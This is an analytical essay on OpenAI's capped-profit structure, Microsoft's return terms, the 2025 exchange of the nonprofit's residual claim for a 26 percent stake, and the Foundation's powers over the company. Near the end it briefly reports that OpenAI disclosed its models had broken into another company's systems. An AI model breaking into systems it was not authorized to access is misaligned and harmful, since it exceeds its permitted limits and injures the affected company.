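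But the notice only protected OpenAI's freedom not to pay. It didn't lower anyone's cap, so investors, unlike most donors, kept a claim to as much as 100 times what they put in. The Aestas agreement gave OpenAI similar discretion over employees' units. Employees needed the company's consent to transfer them, and departing employees would lose all of them if they didn't sign a general release of legal claims within 60 days. These powers let managers withhold money from investors and employees and spend it on OpenAI's growth, but the nonprofit received nothing extra until payouts had reached the caps.

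### A worked example

An invented case shows how the order of payment divides the money. Suppose early investors put in $100 million with a cap of 100 times, and later investors put in $10 billion with a cap of 10 times. The early investors can receive at most $10 billion and the later ones at most $100 billion, so capped claims come to $110 billion. For simplicity, the nonprofit has only the residual claim, and nobody receives anything until a single payout at the end. If *T* is the total paid out and *C* is the sum of the capped claims, then

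nonprofit's part = *T* − *C*, or zero if *C* is larger than *T*.

If the cap rises by 20 percent a year, as has been reported, each dollar of cap in the same example grows to about $6.19 after ten years (1.2 to the tenth power). The $110 billion in claims grows to about $681 billion.

| Total paid out | Nonprofit's part, fixed caps | Nonprofit's part, after ten years of 20 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
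| $50 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $200 billion | $90 billion (45 percent) | Nothing |
| $1 trillion | $890 billion (89 percent) | About $319 billion (32 percent) |

With fixed caps, the nonprofit's percentage of the payout rises with the company's success, from zero to almost 90%. Ordinary shareholders, by contrast, receive the same percentage of any payout.

Because the caps rise, the nonprofit's share depends on when OpenAI pays out as well as how much. The increase works like 20 percent interest on an unpaid debt. In the thirteenth year the investors' claims pass $1 trillion, so the nonprofit would receive nothing even from a payout of that size. OpenAI could still reinvest all its cash, a freedom it had reserved in the purple box, but each year it did so enlarged the claims ahead of the nonprofit's.

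### Microsoft's terms

Microsoft held the largest claim of any outside investor, and most of what the public knows about that claim comes from the Musk trial. In January 2023, *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say* (Mathews and Kahn, 2023) reported the largest of Microsoft's investments, citing unnamed sources. Three years later, Musk's lawyers showed the jury a memo from that same month in which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told its board to expect a return of $92 billion on about $13 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) and The Next Web reported the figure from court.

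The Ithildin digest breaks the sum down by investment:

| Year | Microsoft invested | Maximum return | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion | About 7 |

This breakdown is less certain than the total because the digest is secondhand. But the digest cites the judge's January 2026 order and the parties' pretrial filing. The order, which FindLaw reproduces, presents its factual background as undisputed except where noted. The multiples are also consistent with what OpenAI and Altman had said, since the 2019 multiple of 20 is below the first investors' 100 and the 2021 multiple of 6 is in single digits.

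The Information and The Economist reported the 20 percent increase in 2023, but OpenAI did not acknowledge it at the time. The memo later confirmed it for Microsoft. According to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026), Microsoft's target was to rise with inflation and by an additional 20 percent a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it. Accounts differ on how much of the target this covered. Luciano-Adams applies the increase to the full $92 billion, which would have more than doubled in four years, to about $191 billion before inflation. Ithildin mentions it only for the $60 billion from 2023, which would have brought the total to about $156 billion. Either way, the first year's delay would have added at least $12 billion to the amount due ahead of the nonprofit. Whether the first investors' caps also rose is unclear.

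David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, calculated that OpenAI had to earn $275 billion to pay everyone's claims in full under the 2023 agreement. That total includes the nonprofit's own claim, which the worked example leaves out. The agreement valued the intellectual property the nonprofit had contributed at $60.8 million and capped its claim at 100 times that amount, or $6.08 billion. The first investors had the same multiple, but the nonprofit's claim was only 2.2 percent of the total, and Microsoft's was 15 times as large.

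The employees' claim was even larger. By Ithildin's account, Aestas had a target of $150 billion. If Schizer's total includes it, OpenAI's own staff were entitled to more than half of the first $275 billion. Charity law forbids insiders to take the charity's surplus, but it allows people working for a charity's subsidiary to hold a claim about 25 times the size of the charity's own capped claim if theirs is reasonable pay for their work. Whether $150 billion was reasonable depends heavily on how likely people thought OpenAI was to ever pay it.

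Schizer objected to the proportions. He said a charity may bring in investors, but not on terms that make other people rich without sufficiently funding the nonprofit. He asked whether Microsoft's contribution had really been 15 times more important. This comparison leaves out the residual claim, which was uncapped and belonged only to the nonprofit. Schizer acknowledged the residual but argued that the yearly increases would reduce it.

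Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended the terms as payment for risk. When Musk's lawyer wrote the $92 billion up for the jury, Nadella told him to write "'92,' or 'zero' or 'negative!'" If Microsoft would receive either the full $92 billion or nothing, it needed a 14 percent chance of success to expect its $13 billion back, before counting the years of waiting. A first investor with a cap of 100 times needed a 1 percent chance. Such multiples may therefore have been reasonable when failure was likely, even if they look outrageous after a success. The jury never decided whether the terms were fair to the charity. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) reports that it unanimously found that Musk had sued too late.

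The cap also did not cover everything Microsoft gained. It limited what OpenAI paid Microsoft as an investor, but each investment came with an agreement that also made Microsoft a supplier and a licensee. Microsoft gained rights to provide OpenAI's computing and to build OpenAI's technology into its own products, and it could keep what it earned that way. In 2019, Greg Brockman had stressed that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license its technology, and Microsoft's preferred position covered only technology short of AGI. Musk's lawyer pointed out in court that under the 2023 terms, Microsoft's access included AGI as well. These commercial rights may have mattered more to Microsoft than the $92 billion. The jury also saw an April 2022 email in which Nadella worried that Microsoft would become the next IBM, a once dominant company that the industry had moved past.

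### Was 100 times a limit at all?

The 100-times cap drew doubts on the day OpenAI announced it. TechCrunch noted that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap applied, and reported worries that OpenAI would end up no different from other AI startups. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, a comment first written soon after the announcement, Irpan (2020) compared 100 times with the returns on very successful early investments. Hardly any investment does that well, so on this view OpenAI had given up only profits its investors were unlikely to make.

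OpenAI's growth has weakened this objection, because a cap that looked remote in 2019 was within reach six years later. Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, told Fortune (2026) that he invested $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion. In an ordinary company, that would buy a stake of about 5 percent, which would reach Khosla's $5 billion cap when the company was worth $100 billion. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it reorganized in October 2025, so the cap would have cost Khosla money unless later funding rounds had diluted the stake to less than 1 percent.

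OpenAI's defenders could also reply that the cap was designed for a future in which AGI earned far more than any company ever had, not for ordinary success. A rule for extreme outcomes can matter a great deal even if it probably never applies. Suppose, in the invented example with fixed caps, that OpenAI has a 90 percent chance of paying out $50 billion and a 10 percent chance of paying out $1 trillion. The nonprofit gets nothing in the likely case, but its expected receipts are still $89 billion out of an expected total of $145 billion, or 61 percent, because most of the expected money comes from the unlikely case. Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign behind the open letter against OpenAI's restructuring, makes a related argument for the cap, which is that it limited how much influence investors would have if OpenAI became exceptionally powerful.

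The reply is convincing for the cap OpenAI described in 2019, but less so for the cap in place by 2023. OpenAI limited what each investor could earn but not the total, so every new funding round added claims ahead of the nonprofit's residual, and OpenAI spends so heavily that it needs many rounds. If it had raised another $100 billion at Microsoft's multiple of 6, it would have owed investors up to $600 billion more before the residual began. The 20 percent increases raised that threshold each year. The nonprofit could still have received most of the money in the extreme case, but only if OpenAI's payouts had grown faster than the claims on them.

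While it lasted, the profit cap was the closest thing in OpenAI's structure to a binding rule about who gets the gains. But it only directed returns above the cap to the nonprofit. Whether that money then benefited humanity depended on the nonprofit's directors, who could lawfully have spent it on more AI research. The cap was also a contract, which its parties could agree to change. OpenAI had warned in 2019 that it might "update our implementation as the world changes", and in October 2025 it replaced the capped claims with ordinary shares. The public was not a party to those contracts and had no vote on the exchange. Its protection was the private benefit rule, which requires that a charity giving up something valuable receive fair value in return.

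## How OpenAI exchanged the cap for a 26 percent stake

In October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit exchanged its residual claim for ordinary shares amounting to about 26 percent of the company. Whether it got a fair price depends on how much AGI might earn, how fast the profit caps were rising, and terms that OpenAI has not published.

### From the first plan to the final terms

According to Transformer, news broke in September 2024 that Altman planned to take the business out of the nonprofit board's control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9.

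OpenAI's fundraising had meanwhile come to depend on a new structure. *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from OpenAI's lawyers to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says that many potential investors had declined to invest because OpenAI could not offer investors or employees ordinary shares. Those who did invest made their money conditional on "near-term structure changes". OpenAI had therefore committed itself to changing its structure before anyone had settled what the nonprofit would receive in return.

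OpenAI (2024) set out its first plan in December, in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*. A public benefit corporation would run the whole business. The nonprofit would own shares in it and pursue charitable projects in health care, education and science, but would lose control of the business. The following month, the Financial Times reported that the nonprofit's stake might be worth about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) puts this at 19 percent of the company at its October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, or 9 percent at the $340 billion valuation it was reportedly seeking by January.

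In February 2025, Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, more than three times the reported value of its stake. OpenAI's lawyers dismissed the bid as a pretext for disrupting the company's fundraising. Musk's lawyers had said he would withdraw it if OpenAI dropped its for-profit plan, which makes the accusation plausible. OpenAI's lawyers also argued that the bid was irrelevant because the nonprofit was going to keep control. Buyers usually pay extra for control, so $97.4 billion was not an estimate of the residual claim alone. But OpenAI could not have made this argument before May. When Musk made his offer, OpenAI was still planning for the nonprofit to give up control as well as the residual claim, reportedly for $30 billion.

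On May 5, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. The caps were still to go, however. In September, OpenAI said the nonprofit's new stake would exceed $100 billion, and on October 28 it completed the exchange. At the company's valuation of about $500 billion, the shares came to:

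| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26 percent | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | 27 percent | $135 billion |
| Other investors, current and former employees | 47 percent | $235 billion |

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if their price rises far enough.

Microsoft did well out of the exchange. Its stake in OpenAI was worth more on the first day than its $92 billion target return. With the yearly increases, the target might have passed $135 billion after little more than two years, but it would still have been a cap. In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and lifted a restriction on OpenAI's fundraising that dated from 2019, according to Fortune. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

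### The fair-value test and paragraph 22

The fair-value test compares what a charity gives up with what it receives, both valued at the time of the exchange, so a fair deal can still turn out badly. For example, someone who sells a lottery ticket for its expected value has received a fair price even if the ticket wins the next day.

OpenAI's nonprofit gave up the residual claim and a much smaller capped claim in exchange for the shares, the warrant and a right to help from the company. Under the California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI, the company must give the nonprofit the research, technology and staff time it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

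Bonta agreed not to object to the recapitalization, relying on several assurances from OpenAI. One of them, in paragraph 22 of that agreement, was that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Investment banks use almost the same phrase in fairness opinions, the letters in which they advise a board that a price falls within a reasonable range, but not that it is the best price available.

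The assurance came from OpenAI, and the agreement records no finding by Bonta that the price was fair. In paragraph 28, he says he is "solely relying" on OpenAI's information and assurances. He made his consent conditional on OpenAI having left out no material fact, and he reserved all his rights, so he could reopen the matter if OpenAI's figures were misleading. But the agreement contains no figures that others could check.

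Delaware's review is better evidence that the price was fair. Jennings made the nonprofit's fair financial treatment one of her three aims and hired an investment bank, Moelis & Company, as her own financial adviser. Moelis worked for the regulator, so it had no obvious reason to favor OpenAI's investors. Yet her announcement doesn't include a valuation either. OpenAI says on its website that independent financial advisers assisted the nonprofit's board and that the board approved the terms unanimously, but it doesn't give the advisers' estimates. As Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the old caps, so nobody outside the company can fully value what the nonprofit gave up.

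### Why the residual claim is hard to value

If *T* is again the total paid out and *C* is the sum of the capped claims, the residual claim pays the nonprofit *T* − *C*, or nothing if *T* is less than *C*, while the 26 percent stake pays 0.26 × *T*. With the hypothetical $110 billion from the earlier example as *C*, the two are equal when *T* is about $149 billion (110 divided by 0.74). The nonprofit gets more from the stake below that total and more from the residual claim above it, where the claim's advantage grows by 74 cents with each additional dollar paid out.

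Nobody knows what *T* will be, so the directors had to compare averages over many possible futures. Suppose there are only two:

| Total paid out | Chance | Residual claim | 26 percent stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 90 percent | Nothing | $26 billion |
| $1 trillion | 10 percent | $890 billion | $260 billion |
| Average | | $89 billion | $49 billion |

The 26 percent stake pays more than the residual claim nine times in ten, but on average it is worth little more than half as much. Judged only by the most likely outcome, the nonprofit gave up a claim worth nothing for a stake worth $26 billion. But the residual claim works like a stock option, which pays only above a certain price and becomes more valuable as the future becomes more uncertain, and few companies have a future as uncertain as one trying to build AGI.

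The comparison changes if the caps rise. After ten years of 20 percent increases, the residual claim pays $319 billion in the good future and averages $32 billion, which is less than the stake. A fair price for the nonprofit could therefore depend heavily on how many of the caps were due to rise, but the public has not seen the contracts.

New funding reduces both the Foundation's stake and the old residual claim. If OpenAI issues more stock and the Foundation's share falls from 26 to about 21 percent, the stake's average value in the example drops from $49 billion to $40 billion. Under the old structure, raising another $20 billion at a cap of 6 times would have added $120 billion to *C* and, with fixed caps, reduced the residual claim's average from $89 billion to $77 billion. In either case, the new money might also raise *T*.

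Timing favors the stake because the Foundation can sell shares long before OpenAI pays out any profit. Future money is worth less today under both arrangements, but the residual claim would have brought in nothing until that payout unless the nonprofit found a buyer for it. Suppose the payout is ten years away and investors want a return of 8 percent a year. They would pay about $23 billion today for the stake that averages $49 billion. The Foundation would prefer that $23 billion to an average of $89 billion in ten years only if it believed that money does at least about 14.5 percent more good for every year it arrives sooner. That rate is high but not absurd for a charity that expects AGI soon. Taylor made this case when he wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

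The hardest number to estimate is the chance of an enormous payout. Using the economist Anton Korinek's models of the value of AGI, the journalist Garrison Lovely calculated a value of $30.9 trillion for OpenAI. Even the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of the recapitalization, calls that calculation "deeply silly". But a 1 percent chance of such a payout would add about $308 billion to the average value of the residual claim, again assuming capped claims of $110 billion, and only $80 billion to that of the stake. The $228 billion difference is more than the Foundation's shares were worth in October 2025. Two careful advisers whose estimates of that chance differ by one percentage point could therefore disagree about whether the exchange was generous or ruinous to the Foundation.

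### The warrant

The warrant is meant to give the nonprofit back some of what it lost in scenarios where OpenAI is extremely successful. According to OpenAI, the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the amount will increase the further the price is above that level.

The condition requires the price of one share to rise tenfold, or about 16.6 percent a year until 2040. Taylor's announcement calls this a "valuation milestone", which is less precise because a company can raise its valuation just by selling more shares. From a starting valuation of $500 billion, a tenfold rise in the share price would make OpenAI worth $5 trillion if it issued no new stock, and more if it did. By November 2026, investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, so the share price still had to rise at least fourfold.

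OpenAI hasn't published the exact formula, but its description fits an ordinary warrant. Suppose each share costs $1 at the start and the Foundation may buy 100 shares at $10 each in 2040. If the price is then $9, the right is worthless. If the price is $20, the Foundation gains $10 per share, or $1,000, which is the value of 50 free shares. At $40 it gains $3,000, or 75 free shares.

The warrant helps the nonprofit only if OpenAI becomes one of the most valuable companies in history. The old residual claim started at a much lower level, $275 billion by David Schizer's calculation from the 2023 agreement. Later funding and rising caps would have raised that figure, but probably not close to $5 trillion. Between the two levels, the nonprofit used to be entitled to nearly every additional dollar, and it now gets about a quarter.

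The warrant's size was secret at first. The Foundation's tax filing for 2025, according to The New York Times as quoted by BeauHD, values its rights to OpenAI shares at about $26.8 billion and lists them separately from $140.2 billion in equity. Those rights are presumably the warrant, which would make it worth about a fifth as much as the equity. This figure isn't enough to work out how many shares the Foundation could receive, because the warrant's value also depends on how likely the Foundation thinks a tenfold rise is.

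Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the condition rewards speed and could make the nonprofit less cautious about releasing new models. According to OpenAI's description, only the price at the end of the 15 years counts, so reaching the target in 2030 would earn the Foundation nothing extra. A director who thinks the first company to build AGI will still dominate in 2040 would have a reason to hurry, but the ordinary shares already provide that reason.

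### Did the nonprofit sell too cheaply?

Mowshowitz thinks it did, by a huge amount. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* (2025), he puts the loss at more than $250 billion and possibly more than $500 billion. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- The nonprofit owned most of what OpenAI might earn in the future.
- This was worth far more than what it received.
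- OpenAI could have raised money without giving it up.
- The recapitalization therefore transferred the difference from a charity to investors and employees.

OpenAI largely accepts that the residual claim was a charitable asset. Its lawyers listed "capped and residual equity stakes" as the nonprofit's principal charitable assets. They argued that nobody had diverted these assets to private purposes, and that the recapitalization was "not a sale or a conversion, or anything of the kind". But this defense holds only if the 26 percent stake was worth at least as much as the assets it replaced, because otherwise the exchange diverted charitable wealth.

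Mowshowitz leaves the full calculation of the nonprofit's loss to others, but his figures allow a rough estimate. He cites the financial columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the caps extended to about $272 billion, which is close to Schizer's total. With the caps at that level, the nonprofit loses $250 billion if OpenAI is certain to pay out about $705 billion, and $500 billion if it is certain to pay out about $1.04 trillion. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, the loss is $98 billion. Uncertainty about the payout would increase the loss, and rising caps would reduce it.

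Mowshowitz first assumed that the $500 billion valuation excluded the nonprofit's share, but later corrected this, which makes his larger estimates harder to defend. If the whole company was worth $500 billion, the nonprofit could have lost more than $250 billion only if its old claim was worth over $380 billion. That would have left less than $120 billion for Microsoft, the other investors and the employees. In an earlier post, which Transformer summarizes, Mowshowitz claimed more cautiously that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with over half the shares. At the October valuation, its 26 percent stake was worth at least $120 billion less than that, before counting the warrant.

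A valuation set by investors who expected the caps to disappear is also a poor guide to what the company was worth with the caps in place. In a September 2025 letter, *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, asked what OpenAI would be worth if it kept the caps. He argued that the nonprofit should receive at least the difference between that figure and $500 billion for giving them up. This is a sensible way to measure what investors gained, but part of the difference may be new value, created because OpenAI could now raise money more easily. The nonprofit could fairly ask for some of that new value even though it hadn't lost it.

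Not For Private Gain proposed a more practical test: value the old claims using the financial projections OpenAI has shown its investors. A company contradicts itself if it tells investors that it may earn trillions but tells a regulator that the right to its largest profits is worth little. The group said it would be pleased if the stake and warrant were worth about as much as the old claims on that basis, but thought this unlikely.

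OpenAI's best reply is that the nonprofit now has a smaller share of a much larger total. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post made this point, adding that the effect was impossible to judge without a model and the warrant's terms. In the two-future example with fixed caps, the stake matches the residual claim only if the recapitalization raises OpenAI's average payout by about 80 percent, from $190 billion to $342 billion. An increase that large is easy to believe if OpenAI would otherwise have run out of money and lost to its rivals, but not if it would have raised most of the money anyway.

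Mowshowitz accepts that new investors might refuse a cap, but sees no reason to remove the caps on earlier investors. If new investors had received an uncapped 20 percent of every payout while earlier investors stayed capped at a total of $110 billion, a payout of $1 trillion would give new investors $200 billion, earlier investors $110 billion and the nonprofit $690 billion. The nonprofit's 26 percent stake gives it $260 billion of the same payout.

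OpenAI could answer that some old investors had the power to refuse. Those who had made their money conditional on a new structure might have asked for it back. Mowshowitz finds this implausible, since they had invested when the company was worth less than $200 billion and it was now worth $500 billion. His reply works for them but not for Microsoft, whose contract restricted OpenAI's fundraising and which had no reason to give up that restriction without getting something in return. But Microsoft's bargaining power doesn't explain why early investors such as Khosla Ventures, or employees who had accepted capped units, also needed their limits removed. OpenAI may have needed ordinary shares to recruit new staff, but it could have offered those without changing what earlier staff held.

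The attorneys general publicly defended the deal mainly on safety and control. Mowshowitz himself was "reasonably happy" with the control terms and thought they would matter more than the profits if they lasted. But the nonprofit already controlled OpenAI before the exchange, so keeping some of that control can't count as payment for the residual claim.

The fair-value rule probably raised the price. The nonprofit's reported stake rose from $30 billion to $130 billion in nine months. Much of that came from OpenAI's rising valuation, but the percentage also rose, from between 9 and 19 percent to 26 percent. The published evidence proves neither that 26 percent was enough nor that the exchange was theft, as Mowshowitz charges. OpenAI has the contracts and projections that could settle the question. But even a fair price would not have preserved the rule that returns above the caps go to the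 nonprofit. Charity law protected the value of the nonprofit's assets but let its directors sell its claim to those returns, which had limited everyone else's gains.

### California's nonprofit health insurers

California had dealt with a similar problem in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. When Health Net converted in 1992, a new charity, the California Wellness Foundation, received about $300 million and stock in the business. The largest case was Blue Cross of California, which in 1993 moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, sold about a fifth of the shares to the public and kept the rest. Blue Cross said this was not a conversion and it owed nothing to charity, but state regulators eventually disagreed. When the conversion was completed in 1996, two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare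 Foundation, together received more than $3 billion.

The nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations that petitioned Bonta in April 2025 cited California's handling of health conversions as a model for OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the comparison "misses the mark", because OpenAI's nonprofit was not converting and because the state had relied on a law specific to health facilities. They may be right about that law, but every charity has a general duty to obtain fair value. Their argument that the nonprofit was not converting resembles Blue Cross's original defense, and Blue Cross had kept about 80 percent of its subsidiary, roughly three times the OpenAI Foundation's percentage.

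The Blue Cross charity's stake was easier to value, however, because WellPoint's shares traded on a stock exchange and no investors with capped claims had to be paid before the charity. OpenAI's nonprofit had never owned all of its business's future profits, so the precedent doesn't imply that it should have received the whole company.

The two cases differ more in who received the money. California's new health foundations were separate from the insurers and sold their stock over the following years, so their grants stopped depending on an insurer's profits. Public Citizen similarly wanted OpenAI's payment to go to independent charities. Robert Ross, a former chief executive of the California Endowment, one of those foundations, sat on the commission that advised OpenAI on its charitable work in 2025, and Daniel Zingale, who convened the commission, had been a senior executive at the endowment.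 But the shares went to OpenAI's own nonprofit, and all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board.

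## What the nonprofit's control of OpenAI covers

The OpenAI Foundation gave up its claim to profits above the caps, but it kept the power to choose the directors who run the business. That power could still affect who gains from AI, because directors could order low prices or large gifts and the Foundation could replace any who refused. But the restructuring agreements, which contain strict terms about safety and few about money, don't require the Foundation to use its control in this way.

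### Class N stock

The Foundation can appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors because it alone holds a special class of shares, Class N. Under the California Attorney General's agreement, it keeps this power for as long as it holds Class N stock. One Class N share gives it a majority of the votes in director elections, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), a critical study from Harvard Law School.

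Other shareholders can't appoint directors, but they can remove some of them. Fried and Reiter write that holders of two-thirds of the votes the Foundation doesn't hold can dismiss up to a third of the board in any 12 months, or three directors on a board of nine. If votes follow the shareholdings of October 2025, Microsoft has more than a third of those votes (27 of 74), so it could block a dismissal alone.

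Fried and Reiter think this power matters little, because the Foundation can immediately fill the empty seat with someone of its choice. Not For Private Gain objects that shareholders could use it against directors they consider too devoted to the mission. Even if the replacement held the same views, directors who wanted to keep their seats would have a reason to be careful with investors' money.

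### Acts that need the Foundation's approval

OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its corporate governance guidelines;
- change its stated mission;
- sell the company or material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create or issue other stock that can vote on directors, with some exceptions;
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of Class N.

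Most of these approvals protect the Foundation's control. The approval of a sale has the most direct effect on gains. If a buyer offered $1 trillion for OpenAI, the Foundation could refuse, or could agree only if the buyer committed to cheap access for poor countries. But this bargaining power is useful only if someone wants to buy the company.

### Safety and security decisions

Paragraph 8 of the California agreement contains the strictest duty, which is to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. In May 2025, Not For Private Gain had warned that directors of a public benefit corporation would have no such overriding duty unless the company's certificate created one. The attorneys general obtained the clause, but only for safety and security. Under the old structure, the mission came before profit in every decision, and OpenAI reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, so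 the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it. The nonprofit now has no special right over AGI beyond its safety powers and its choice of directors.

OpenAI hasn't publicly defined "safety and security". Fried and Reiter expect the term to apply broadly, since many AI projects raise safety questions. Not For Private Gain expresses regret that the duty doesn't explicitly cover other decisions in which profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying. The standard is also vague because OpenAI's one-sentence mission no longer mentions safety. Fortune (2026) quotes Ebrahim's concern that this omission will make it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety.

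The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. It can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not serve as a director. Ordinarily, however, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, according to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). To stop a release, the committee has to notice a problem and step in.

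These powers can cost investors a great deal without giving anyone else the money. Suppose the committee blocks a model that would have earned $10 billion. The Foundation, with 26 percent of the shares, bears $2.6 billion of the loss, the other shareholders bear $7.4 billion, and customers go without the product. The public may be much safer, but it receives none of the $10 billion. Directors might try to stretch "safety" to cover mass unemployment or extreme inequality, though nothing in the agreement suggests that the term includes either.

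### Prices, dividends and new shares

The California agreement leaves prices and dividends to the directors' judgment and sets no minimum for the Foundation's percentage of the company. In a 2026 statement, OpenAI described making advanced AI "abundant, affordable, safe, useful" as the central question for its next phase. Affordability is a promise about how OpenAI will distribute its gains, but the agreement does not require OpenAI to keep it.

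| Decision | Who decides | What they must consider |
|---|---|---|
| Halting a model's release | The Foundation's safety committee | Only the mission |
| Selling the company | The company's board, with the Foundation's approval | The board balances interests, and the Foundation follows the mission |
| Product prices | The company's managers and board | A balance of stockholders, people affected and the mission |
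| Dividends | The company's board | The same balance |
| Issuing stock that can't vote on directors | The company's board | The same balance |
| Selling the Foundation's own shares | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's mission |

The rule on new stock protects the Foundation's votes but not its share of the profits. Stock that carries no vote on directors doesn't need approval under this rule, even though issuing it dilutes the Foundation's 26 percent stake. The agreement summarizes longer documents, which may contain further protections.

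The Foundation's directors have a general duty to advance the mission, including when they choose the company's directors. If AGI were making its owners rich and most other people poorer, the Foundation's directors could hardly claim to fulfil that duty by reappointing a board that refused to respond. In less extreme cases, they could accept almost any division of the gains. Premise 3, that the promise binds those who decide, is therefore much stronger for decisions about dangerous releases than for decisions about high prices.

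### Selling the shares and keeping control

The Foundation's power over the board comes from its Class N shares, so the Foundation could sell some or all of its ordinary shares and still appoint the directors.

In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, published in Fortune in July, Bracy and Orson Aguilar (2026) warn that buyers of OpenAI's stock would be putting money into a company controlled by a charity that must put its mission ahead of the share price, and that might no longer own any of the shares whose value it could reduce. They want the US securities regulator to pause the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI fully discloses such risks. Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations.

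A smaller Foundation stake in OpenAI could help the public, though it worries investors. A price cut that costs OpenAI $1 billion in profit costs the Foundation $260 million at its 26 percent stake, but would cost it $50 million at 5 percent and nothing if it had sold every share. A Foundation that had sold its shares and invested the money elsewhere could judge prices without worrying about its own income. But it would miss any later rise in OpenAI's value, so the public would depend more on how the Foundation used its control.

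A stock market listing doesn't by itself end that control. But Class N could lower the price of OpenAI's shares, because buyers may pay less for a company whose controller can override them. If the discount were 5 percent on a value of $1.25 trillion, removing it would gain shareholders about $62 billion in total, including about $16 billion for the Foundation if it still owned 26 percent. So the Foundation would have a financial reason to give up control.

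Under the agreement, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up Class N. The Foundation must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control or to a material reduction in Class N's rights. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that these rights, and the safety committee's contractual powers, will remain in force after a listing. A listing would require OpenAI to publish more about its governance, which would help outsiders judge how effective the Foundation's control is.

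### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The nonprofit's board used its control most boldly in November 2023, when it had more legal power than it has now. At the time, it controlled the operating company directly, and investors could not vote to remove a director.

On November 17, the board fired Altman as chief executive and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, got only a few minutes' notice. It and other investors, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, pressed for his return. When Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the board that it could not have a duty to let the company die, one director replied that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission".

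OpenAI's staff forced the board to reinstate Altman within five days. Microsoft had offered to hire him and his colleagues for a new research team, and about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move there unless he came back and the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter even though he had voted as a director to dismiss Altman. Of the four directors who had removed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

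Fried and Reiter think the board acted at least partly out of fear about safety, but Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust instead. Either way, legal control did not let the board run a company whose most valuable staff were ready to leave for a rival that could afford to employ them.

Employees could make the same threat to leave if a board tried to redirect OpenAI's gains. If the board gave half of future profits to the public, employees paid in shares would lose much of their expected wealth, and competitors could offer to make up the difference. A modest price cut would be less likely to provoke a walkout.

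### How the Foundation has used its control since

The best evidence of active oversight is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said the company had not resisted. His testimony shows that the committee can slow a release, but without the names of the models or the length of the delays, outsiders cannot tell how much money OpenAI gave up.

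Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation differently at the same trial, calling it a "grantmaking organization" and saying that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety researchers on the Foundation's staff, so he may only have meant that the Foundation doesn't do technical work. Still, his description leaves out the oversight that the agreements assign to the Foundation. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants.

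In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the safety committee had any part in the decisions that led to the break-in.

Until September, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The agreement required a second by late October. On September 9, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He can observe the company's board meetings but cannot vote. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which critics published a year after the restructuring, counts two directors out of 11 who serve only the Foundation. The other nine also sit on the company's board, so they have to oversee themselves.

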